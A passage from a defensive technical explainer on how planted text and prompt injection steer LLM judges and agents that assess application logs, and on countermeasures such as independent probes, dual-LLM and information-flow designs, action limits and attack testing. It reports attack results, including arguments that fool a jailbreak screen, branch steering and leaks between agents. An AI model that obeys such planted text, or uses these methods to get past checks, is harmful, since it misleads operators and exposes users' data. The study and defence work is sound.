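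Some of the planted text in these tests contained no command, only a flawed argument for a wrong answer. Such arguments reversed 77.2% of Jev's correct decisions, and most of the resulting answers that passed the 0.8 threshold were wrong. The researchers also tried an argument on Agentgateway, open-source software that can use Jev to screen messages sent to a language model. Agentgateway rejects messages with a risk score of 2 or more out of 3. The argument lowered one forbidden message's jailbreak score from 2.5 to 1.8, so the message got through.

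The 41.3% of answers with confidence below the 0.8 threshold would have gone to a person, so an outsider can also overload the operator's reviewers with text that only lowers the judge's confidence.

Low confidence was an even weaker sign of an attack in Azizi and colleagues' tests of small open models that decide whether to allow or block something. Across 1,410 decisions that an attack reversed, the average distance from the 50% mark was 0.149 before the attack and 0.151 after it. A threshold that sent 5% of clean cases to review reduced the share of prohibited items that got through under attack only from 60.1% to 56.7%. With half of the clean cases sent to review, 25.3% still got through. The models performed poorly even without an attack, with accuracies between 36% and 72% on tasks where guessing would score 50%.

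One attack used only routine server log lines. The model had to block any action that was irreversible and that the user had not approved. It blocked every such action until the researchers added six log lines on topics such as request limits and response times, after which it allowed 63% of them. The lines contained no instructions and were irrelevant to the decision. In one published example, the probability of blocking fell from 0.58 to 0.48, so the model had only slightly favoured blocking before the lines were added. An application that prints a lot of irrelevant text might shift a weak judge in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

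### Asking a second reader

An operator can also ask another model, or ask the same model again in different words, and treat disagreement as a warning. Yao and colleagues tried both on articles with the certain note. When the note had hijacked one of the three provider-run models, a second one also chose the attacker's topic in 99% to 100% of cases. When the researchers rephrased the question, shuffled the topics and gave them new codes, the hijacked model still chose the attacker's topic every time.

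They then built a check that raised an alarm if the two phrasings gave different answers or if the model's confidence in the first answer was too low. It missed 99% to 100% of the hijacks on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. On gpt-6-luna, the two phrasings gave different answers on 7% of clean articles, which alone exceeded the 5% limit on false alarms.

This near-total agreement does not prove that the models share a weakness. Suppose an attack fools each of two readers 99% of the time and their errors are independent. It then fools both of them 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time, so they agree on the wrong answer about 98% of the time by chance alone. In general, if an attack fools one reader with probability p and the other with probability q, then

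max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fooled) ≤ min(p, q)

With p and q both at 99%, the result must lie between 98% and 99%, no matter how the errors are related. The certain note worked so often that the test could not show whether the two readers shared a weakness or had separate ones. Either way, the second reader gives the operator almost no protection.

Whether two models err on the same articles matters more when attacks succeed less often. The plain note fooled gpt-6-luna on 60% of articles and Kimi-K3 on 27%. If the operator acted only when both agreed, the note would succeed about 16% of the time if the errors were independent, and anywhere from 0% to 27% otherwise. A 27% rate would be no better than using Kimi-K3 alone. Yao and colleagues do not report how often the plain note fooled both models on the same article.

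Tests without an attacker suggest that operators should not assume a second model's errors are independent of the first's. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more correlated errors, so replacing both models with stronger ones may not make their errors more independent.

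Showing that errors are related requires a comparison with chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses two models' separate error rates to calculate how often they would give the same wrong answer by chance, then compares this with how often they do. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a different chance baseline and finds signs that models from different companies share some confident errors. Its sample is small, and one comparison, with 12 shared errors, is not statistically significant. An operator could run the same kind of test on attacked logs, using attacks that succeed perhaps a third of the time so that the result isn't fixed in advance.

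A second model helps most when text that fools the first often fails on the second. *JevAdvBench* tested text developed against Jev on eight other models, without adapting it, and reversed 34.0% to 51.7% of their correct decisions. A second model would therefore have resisted many of the attacks, although Hu and colleagues do not report how often the same text fooled both models. Planted commands worked least often on two models that match the meaning of a text to each option and do not follow instructions. But these two were right only about half the time without an attack, so they would be poor choices for a second opinion.

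An attacker who knows about both readers can search for text that fools both. Azizi and colleagues tested a check that asked the same model twice, with different option names, and blocked the action if the answers differed. When the attacker searched for text that worked with both sets of names, the attack's success rate on one model rose from an average of 52.5% to 71.6%.

The operator also loses some correct verdicts by requiring agreement. If each of two judges accepts 97% of healthy applications, both accept between 94% and 97% of them, and the rest go to review. Those reviews are worthwhile if the second judge catches accidental errors or attacks made for a different model, but they achieve little against text that fools both judges.

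The second reader is more useful if it does not receive the attacker's text. In the running example, one judge could read the whole log and another only the parts that outsiders cannot write, so a login name could steer only the first. Azizi and colleagues tested a similar restriction by giving their models only parsed values, such as the address an agent wanted to contact. False notes attached to those values had succeeded 53% of the time on average, but never succeeded under the restriction. Misleading values, such as an outside address that contained the company's own domain name, still succeeded 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. A fixed rule in ordinary code made no mistakes on the same values, though the researchers had built the test so that such a rule existed.

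None of these arrangements helps against a hostile developer who writes the whole log, because every model reads the same false evidence. The supervisor needs independent evidence, such as a probe on another machine that looks for a test photograph.

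## Limiting what a wrong assessment can do

None of the defences described so far stops every attack, so an operator has to plan for some applications steering their own assessments. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from Meta, the security company Gray Swan AI and other organisations, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 prompt-injection attempts against agents built on 13 leading models. Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

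Repeated attempts raise these rates. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models do better, but the operator still has to consider what happens after a wrong verdict.

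### What each verdict controls

If a label only sets the order in which people read logs, a hostile application that steers its label makes people read its log later. The harm stays small as long as they eventually read the whole queue. If they never reach the bottom, the lowest-ranked logs go unread, which has the same effect as dismissing them.

If a FAILED verdict triggers a restart, an outsider who steers the verdict can interrupt a healthy service for a minute, or cause a long outage by doing it repeatedly. The operator can cap the number of restarts. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security tool that limits how many actions it takes in each cycle and waits before the same rule can act on the same target again.

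If a READY label gives the photo-backup application network access, a hostile version can send the user's photographs to its developer. The operator can withdraw the access afterwards but cannot get the photographs back. A label that changes other systems can do the most damage. For example, a FAILED label might lead a repair program to install an older server version that twenty other applications also use, and perhaps nobody would connect a later break-in with that label.

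The expected loss over a year is

E = n × h × D

where n is the number of attacked checks, h is the chance that an attack steers the verdict and D is the average damage from one steered verdict. The table uses invented damages, in hours of work, and assumes 100 attacked checks a year.

| What the label does | Damage per steered verdict | Yearly loss if 10% of attacks succeed | Yearly loss if 5% succeed |
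|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts a queue that people read in full | 0.5 hours | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Restarts the application | 2 hours | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| Grants network access | 40 hours | 400 hours | 200 hours |
| Changes other systems | 400 hours | 4,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

Suppose the operator lets a newly approved application contact only its own backup server for the first week, so that a wrong READY causes four hours of damage instead of 40. The yearly loss falls from 400 hours to 40 even if attacks succeed as often as before. Halving the success rate would save only 200 hours. The operator also has more control over the damage, since attackers can raise the success rate h by improving their text and the number of attempts n by trying more often.

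An average can hide a rare disaster. An average loss of 400 hours per mistake might come from 99 harmless mistakes and one that causes a loss of 40,000 hours. An operator who could not survive a loss that large should look at the worst case as well as the average.

### Evidence that the application did not write

Independent evidence is a measurement that the assessed application cannot write or forge. Some common measurements meet this definition only in part.

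A program's exit status is a number it passes to the operating system when it ends, and zero conventionally means success. An outsider who can write to the log cannot directly change this number. But the application's developer chooses it, so a hostile application can fail and still return zero. A running application has no exit status. The operating system can report that its process is alive, but a process can stay alive without doing any work.

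An external probe, such as one that uploads a photograph and later retrieves it, tests what the application does. A hostile application may recognise the probe by its address, its account or a test picture it has seen before, and handle the probe's files correctly while mishandling other users' files. The operator can make this harder by using ordinary-looking accounts and a new random picture each time. The application might also keep the picture in memory without saving it to disk, so the probe should restart the application before retrieving the picture. Even a good probe shows only that backup works, and cannot rule out that the application also sends copies to someone else.

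A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If the hash of the installed program matches the hash of a version someone has reviewed, the two files are almost certainly identical. The match is only as reliable as the review, because a malicious file that passed review would also match. A harmless program can also download hostile code after it starts, and an attacker may replace the file between the check and the launch. The supervisor should therefore compute the hash itself from a copy that the application cannot alter, start that copy immediately afterwards, and restrict what the application can download.

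COBRA, a system for agents that operate web pages, stores a hash of each tool or site description that the user approves and stops if the description later changes. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested this check on five cases with altered descriptions. None led to the harmful action with the complete system, but four did when the researchers switched off the check.

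Records kept by a cloud provider are another source. Manivannan and Alharthi group events into sessions using only fields that the provider derives, such as the identity and the network address, so an attacker cannot move an event into another session by choosing a misleading file name. But their prototype does not yet protect the model from the client's text. They also use a decoy, a storage area that no legitimate program needs to open, so any contact with it is suspicious whatever the visitor writes. An operator could place a decoy outside the photo folder and treat access by the backup application as an alarm, though this would miss a hostile application that never touches the decoy.

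### An alarm that the judge can raise but not clear

One safeguard is to have the supervisor open the application only if the probe passes and the judge reports no fault. A hostile application that steers the judge to READY must still pass the probe. If it passes the probe with probability r, its chance of being opened cannot exceed r, whatever it prints. This limit does not hold if the supervisor accepts either a successful probe or a READY verdict, because steering the judge is then enough.

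Letting either the probe or the judge send an application to review produces more false alarms. Suppose the supervisor starts 1,000 healthy applications a day. The probe wrongly fails ten of them, and the judge wrongly reports a fault in 30. If the errors are unrelated, about 40 healthy applications go to review instead of ten. At five minutes each, the extra reviews take about two and a half hours a day. This may be worthwhile if the judge catches faults that the probe misses, but the operator should count those faults before deciding.

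Outsiders can add to the false alarms by steering verdicts to FAILED. The judge's alarm should therefore trigger a minor action, such as a second probe, and never shut down a service on its own. As with a missing verdict, an outsider should not be able to cause an outage with one login name.

An attacker may also try to prevent a necessary response to a genuine alarm. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan in advance against rules about the whole sequence of steps. One rule requires the agent to resolve every incident ticket it opens or escalate it to the response team. Another requires approval before the agent isolates a computer from the network. The checker rejected all seven of the researchers' unsafe plans, including one that never isolated the infected computer. A simplified checker that inspected tool calls one at a time caught only one of the seven,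 since a missing step produces no call to inspect. The researchers chose the rules to show this difference, so the result does not measure how often such attacks occur.

One-way authority works better for the supervisor than for alert triage, because in triage the language model saves work by dismissing alerts. A triage operator can have people review a random sample of the dismissed alerts. If they review 5% and an attacker steers 20 dismissals, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Ordinary code picks the sample at random, so the attacker cannot influence which alerts it picks, though the text may still fool a reviewer.

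### One application in each prompt

An operator can save money by assessing several applications in one call, because the template appears only once, but this lets one hostile application affect the verdicts on the others. If the template takes 600 tokens and each application's text takes 1,000, five separate prompts use 8,000 tokens and one combined prompt uses 5,600.

*Efficient but Vulnerable* (2025) studies this problem in batches of questions from different users. A malicious question can make the model add a phishing link to its answers to the other questions, or reason wrongly about them. The photo-backup application could similarly add text that makes a rival's healthy application look broken. One steered prompt could cause five wrong verdicts, so D in the expected-loss formula may rise about fivefold.

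The supervisor should start each check with only the operator's template and one application's text. If it reuses the same conversation, the earlier logs stay in the model's context even if each check is a separate call. Keeping a shared memory or picking examples from recent logs causes the same problem.

A diagnosis sometimes needs information from several applications, for example when backups fail because a separate database has stopped. The supervisor can supply its own measurement, such as a failed connection test to the database, or a coded diagnosis from a separate check. The coded diagnosis may be wrong, but it cannot carry the hostile text.

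### Diagnosis without the power to repair

The model that writes the diagnosis should have only read access. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of systems that help run online services, also separates agents that investigate from agents that can make changes, and limits the second group through approval or a restricted set of actions. Read access also needs limits. If a "read" tool can fetch any web address, a steered agent can send a password to the attacker by including it in the address.

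A separate program can then choose repairs from an approved list. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, whose model can propose only five kinds of action: restarting a service, draining its traffic, shifting traffic elsewhere, limiting requests or restoring an earlier configuration. Each proposal states the action and target in a fixed form, so ordinary code can assess it before anything runs, and can do so more reliably than with a free-form shell command.

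A fixed list of actions still lets an attacker influence which action is chosen and what it targets. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation* makes this point about its own design. Its tool accepts a network address only if the text matches the strict format of an address, and then inserts it into a prepared command, so hostile text cannot add a second command. But the backup server's address also has a valid format, so if an outsider causes the model to identify that server as attacking the application, the tool could block it and stop every backup.

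The operator therefore also has to restrict what a change can target. *Spike-Killer* (2026), a proposal based on a pilot on one Windows workstation, uses ordinary code to check each target against a list, save the current state before a change, ask for approval if the change is serious, and compare the result with the requested state. For the photo-backup application, the list might allow one restart an hour and deleting files in a single cache folder. It would not include restoring an old server version, so a false diagnosis that recommended this could not trigger it.

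### What the person approving a repair should see

Human approval protects the operator only if the reviewer reads and can understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do (some reports involved both). A request to run an installation script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

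The reviewer also needs the evidence behind the request. In the experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), showing reviewers the evidence accounted for most of the fall in unsafe approvals. A summary of the action's consequences was associated with a further fall and faster decisions, although the estimates were very uncertain. The study did not test whether reviewers notice a wrong summary. Half of its requests were malicious, whereas a real reviewer may see hundreds of harmless ones in a row and stop looking closely.

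An approval screen could show the supervisor the proposed repair, the services it would affect and the raw log lines that led to the diagnosis. It should label who wrote each part. If a recommendation to install an older version came from the username field of a failed login, the screen would show it inside that field and label it as text from an unidentified visitor. The operator's own software must add these labels, because a language model that has read the log could get them wrong. The screen should also replace invisible and control characters with visible codes, so the supervisor reads the same text as the model.

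This arrangement works best against an outsider. If a hostile developer wrote the whole log, every line has the same mark, so the reviewer needs independent evidence to judge whether any of it is true.

### Keeping hostile text away from the plan

Some agent designs apply these limits automatically. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states their shared principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

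The simplest design splits the work between a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and a privileged model that acts, as in Jacob and colleagues' agents. Software developer Simon Willison proposed this dual-LLM pattern in 2023, and CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on it.

Suppose the operator asks a CaMeL agent to find out why backups are failing and to clear the cache if the disk is full. The agent would work like this:

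1. The privileged model sees only the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that reads the log, asks whether the disk is full, clears the cache if the answer is yes and files a ticket otherwise.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the log.
3. The quarantined model reads the log and returns yes or no.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
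5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call and the tags on its inputs against the operator's rules.

If a username in the log contains text recommending an old server version, that text cannot add an installation step, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing it. Security researchers call this protection control-flow integrity. The tags in steps 4 and 5 guard against a different attack, in which the program already includes an installation step and takes the version number from the log, so the outsider could fill in a vulnerable version. A rule that accepts version numbers only from the operator's own list would block the call.

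Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In those results, no injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

Information-flow control applies similar rules to an agent that plans as it goes. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, labels each piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything computed from both kinds is untrusted:

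T ⊔ U = U

where ⊔ means "combine the labels". FIDES allows a consequential tool call only if the decision to make it and all of its inputs are trusted, though an operator can relax the rule for particular inputs. If the planning model read the log, its later decisions would be untrusted and FIDES would block most repairs. So FIDES stores the log in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it in a fixed format.

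With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues switched off the rule checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding the text was not enough by itself.

Labels also cause practical problems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of label explosion, where labels spread until every piece of data carries all of them and they no longer distinguish one piece from another. Someone also has to assign the first labels correctly. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version of FIDES treats data that someone forgot to label as trusted. The approach in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation* would at least check the format of such a value, which is a reason to use both kinds of control.

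### Gaps between agents and between branches

A system of several agents can be insecure even if each agent follows these rules. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one CaMeL agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address too. The first two agents treated this instruction as data, but the coordinator put the summary, which contained it, into its request to the third agent. The third agent's privileged model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and added the extra email to its plan.

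The supervisor would have the same gap if it pasted a steered diagnosis into a request to a repair agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues close it by sending instructions and data through separate channels, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing text from a tool. Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with the separate channels.

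The protection made the agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance and other professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the loss from CaMeL was 13.4 points. *SPA* (2026) extends information-flow control across requests, which matters if a supervisor stores diagnoses for later use.

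Even a fixed plan may contain a choice that depends on untrusted text. In the photo-backup example, hostile text cannot add an installation step, but it can make the quarantined model answer yes, which causes the program to clear the cache. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. In its example, an agent following a permitted plan clicks an advertisement because it looks like a cookie notice.

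Zingrillo and colleagues found that, on 74 attack cases, branch steering succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a dual-LLM agent. Before the agent reads any web page, the defense COBRA sets limits on each branch, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. Software at the network boundary then checks every outgoing request. No attack succeeded against COBRA in 199 cases, and it kept 97% of the dual-LLM agent's performance on harmless tasks.

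The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits on the current branch, so that zero does not rule out harm within those limits. If the plan lets the supervisor open an application after a READY answer, opening a hostile one breaks no limit and would not count as a successful attack.

### Why these guarantees do not make a verdict true

These designs track where text came from and control what the system does with it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models such agents mathematically and proves a related property called noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted data cannot change any value the system treats as trusted.

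A semantic check's verdict is meant to depend on the application's text, so noninterference requires that the verdict be labeled untrusted. If the operator allows only trusted values to grant network access, the verdict cannot grant it, and the operator must use something else, such as a probe. If the operator makes an exception for this verdict, the application's text can again influence who gets access. The noninterference theorem still guarantees that the text cannot affect other trusted values, but it does not guarantee that a READY verdict is correct.

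A provenance label doesn't protect against false text, because the label can be accurate when the text is false. The system may correctly record that the photo-backup application wrote "212 photographs uploaded" even though the application uploaded none. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL explicitly excludes attacks whose only effect is misleading text, such as a false summary. A semantic check that triggers an action requires untrusted text to drive that action, and they describe tasks of this kind as the deepest open problem in this area.

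*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites a test in which planted comments claiming that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. Those models could read the code itself, but a model that sees only a log has less to check such a claim against.

### Testing before use

An operator should test the judge on matched inputs. The operator might collect 300 logs from applications whose true condition is known from independent evidence, and prepare three versions of each: the clean log, the log with harmless text added to one field, and the log with hostile text of the same length in the same place. The application's condition, the template and the model stay the same. Suppose the judge gives the wrong label on nine clean logs, 15 with harmless additions and 60 with hostile ones. The extra text alone accounts for about six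 more errors, and the hostile content for about 45 more.

The hostile versions should include false evidence as well as instructions, and some should try to produce a FAILED verdict instead of READY. The operator should count missing verdicts separately. Running the whole system in a sandbox to record which actions follow is also useful, because a steered label does less harm if the action rules block it than if it affects a live service.

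Testing against a fixed set of attacks is only a starting point. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's tests with attackers who optimise their text against the defence in place, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a thorough test should include human attackers too. The test should also give attackers realistic resources. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, attackers did better when they kept a database of strategies that had worked on earlier examples, as a persistent attacker would. The operator should assume that a hostile developer can make unlimited private attempts against the same model.

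A failed attack may only show that the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against permissions that a language model can update. Progent cut the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as routine so that the language model would permit it, but this attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They suggest that the disguise also made the agent less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. The trial used one small model, came from a security company and has not been peer reviewed. Progent also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, a drop that an operator who recorded only blocked attacks would miss.

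The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how many of the logs are attacked. Suppose a check raises an alarm on 90% of attacked logs and 3% of clean ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 97% of alarms are genuine. If only one log in 1,000 is attacked in normal use, 100,000 checks produce 90 genuine alarms and 2,997 false ones, so about 3% of alarms are genuine. The operator should first run the check on ordinary traffic for a few weeks, without letting it trigger any action, to find out how many alarms people would have to review.

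Finally, a test with no successful attacks does not prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is h, the chance of seeing no successes in 120 independent trials is (1 − h)¹²⁰. This falls to 5% when

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 0.025

so 0 successes in 120 trials still allows a rate of about 2.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A quick approximation for n trials is 3/n. Peters-Gill and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.4% for their 0 successes in 949 trials, using a slightly more cautious formula. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, an operator would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

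The trials also have to resemble the attacks that the system will face. They should use many different texts, though even then they cannot cover better methods that attackers find later. With the invented damages used earlier, a true rate of 2.5% means an expected loss of one hour per attack if the label is used to grant network access and ten hours if it is used to change other systems, so the second use may need a longer test.
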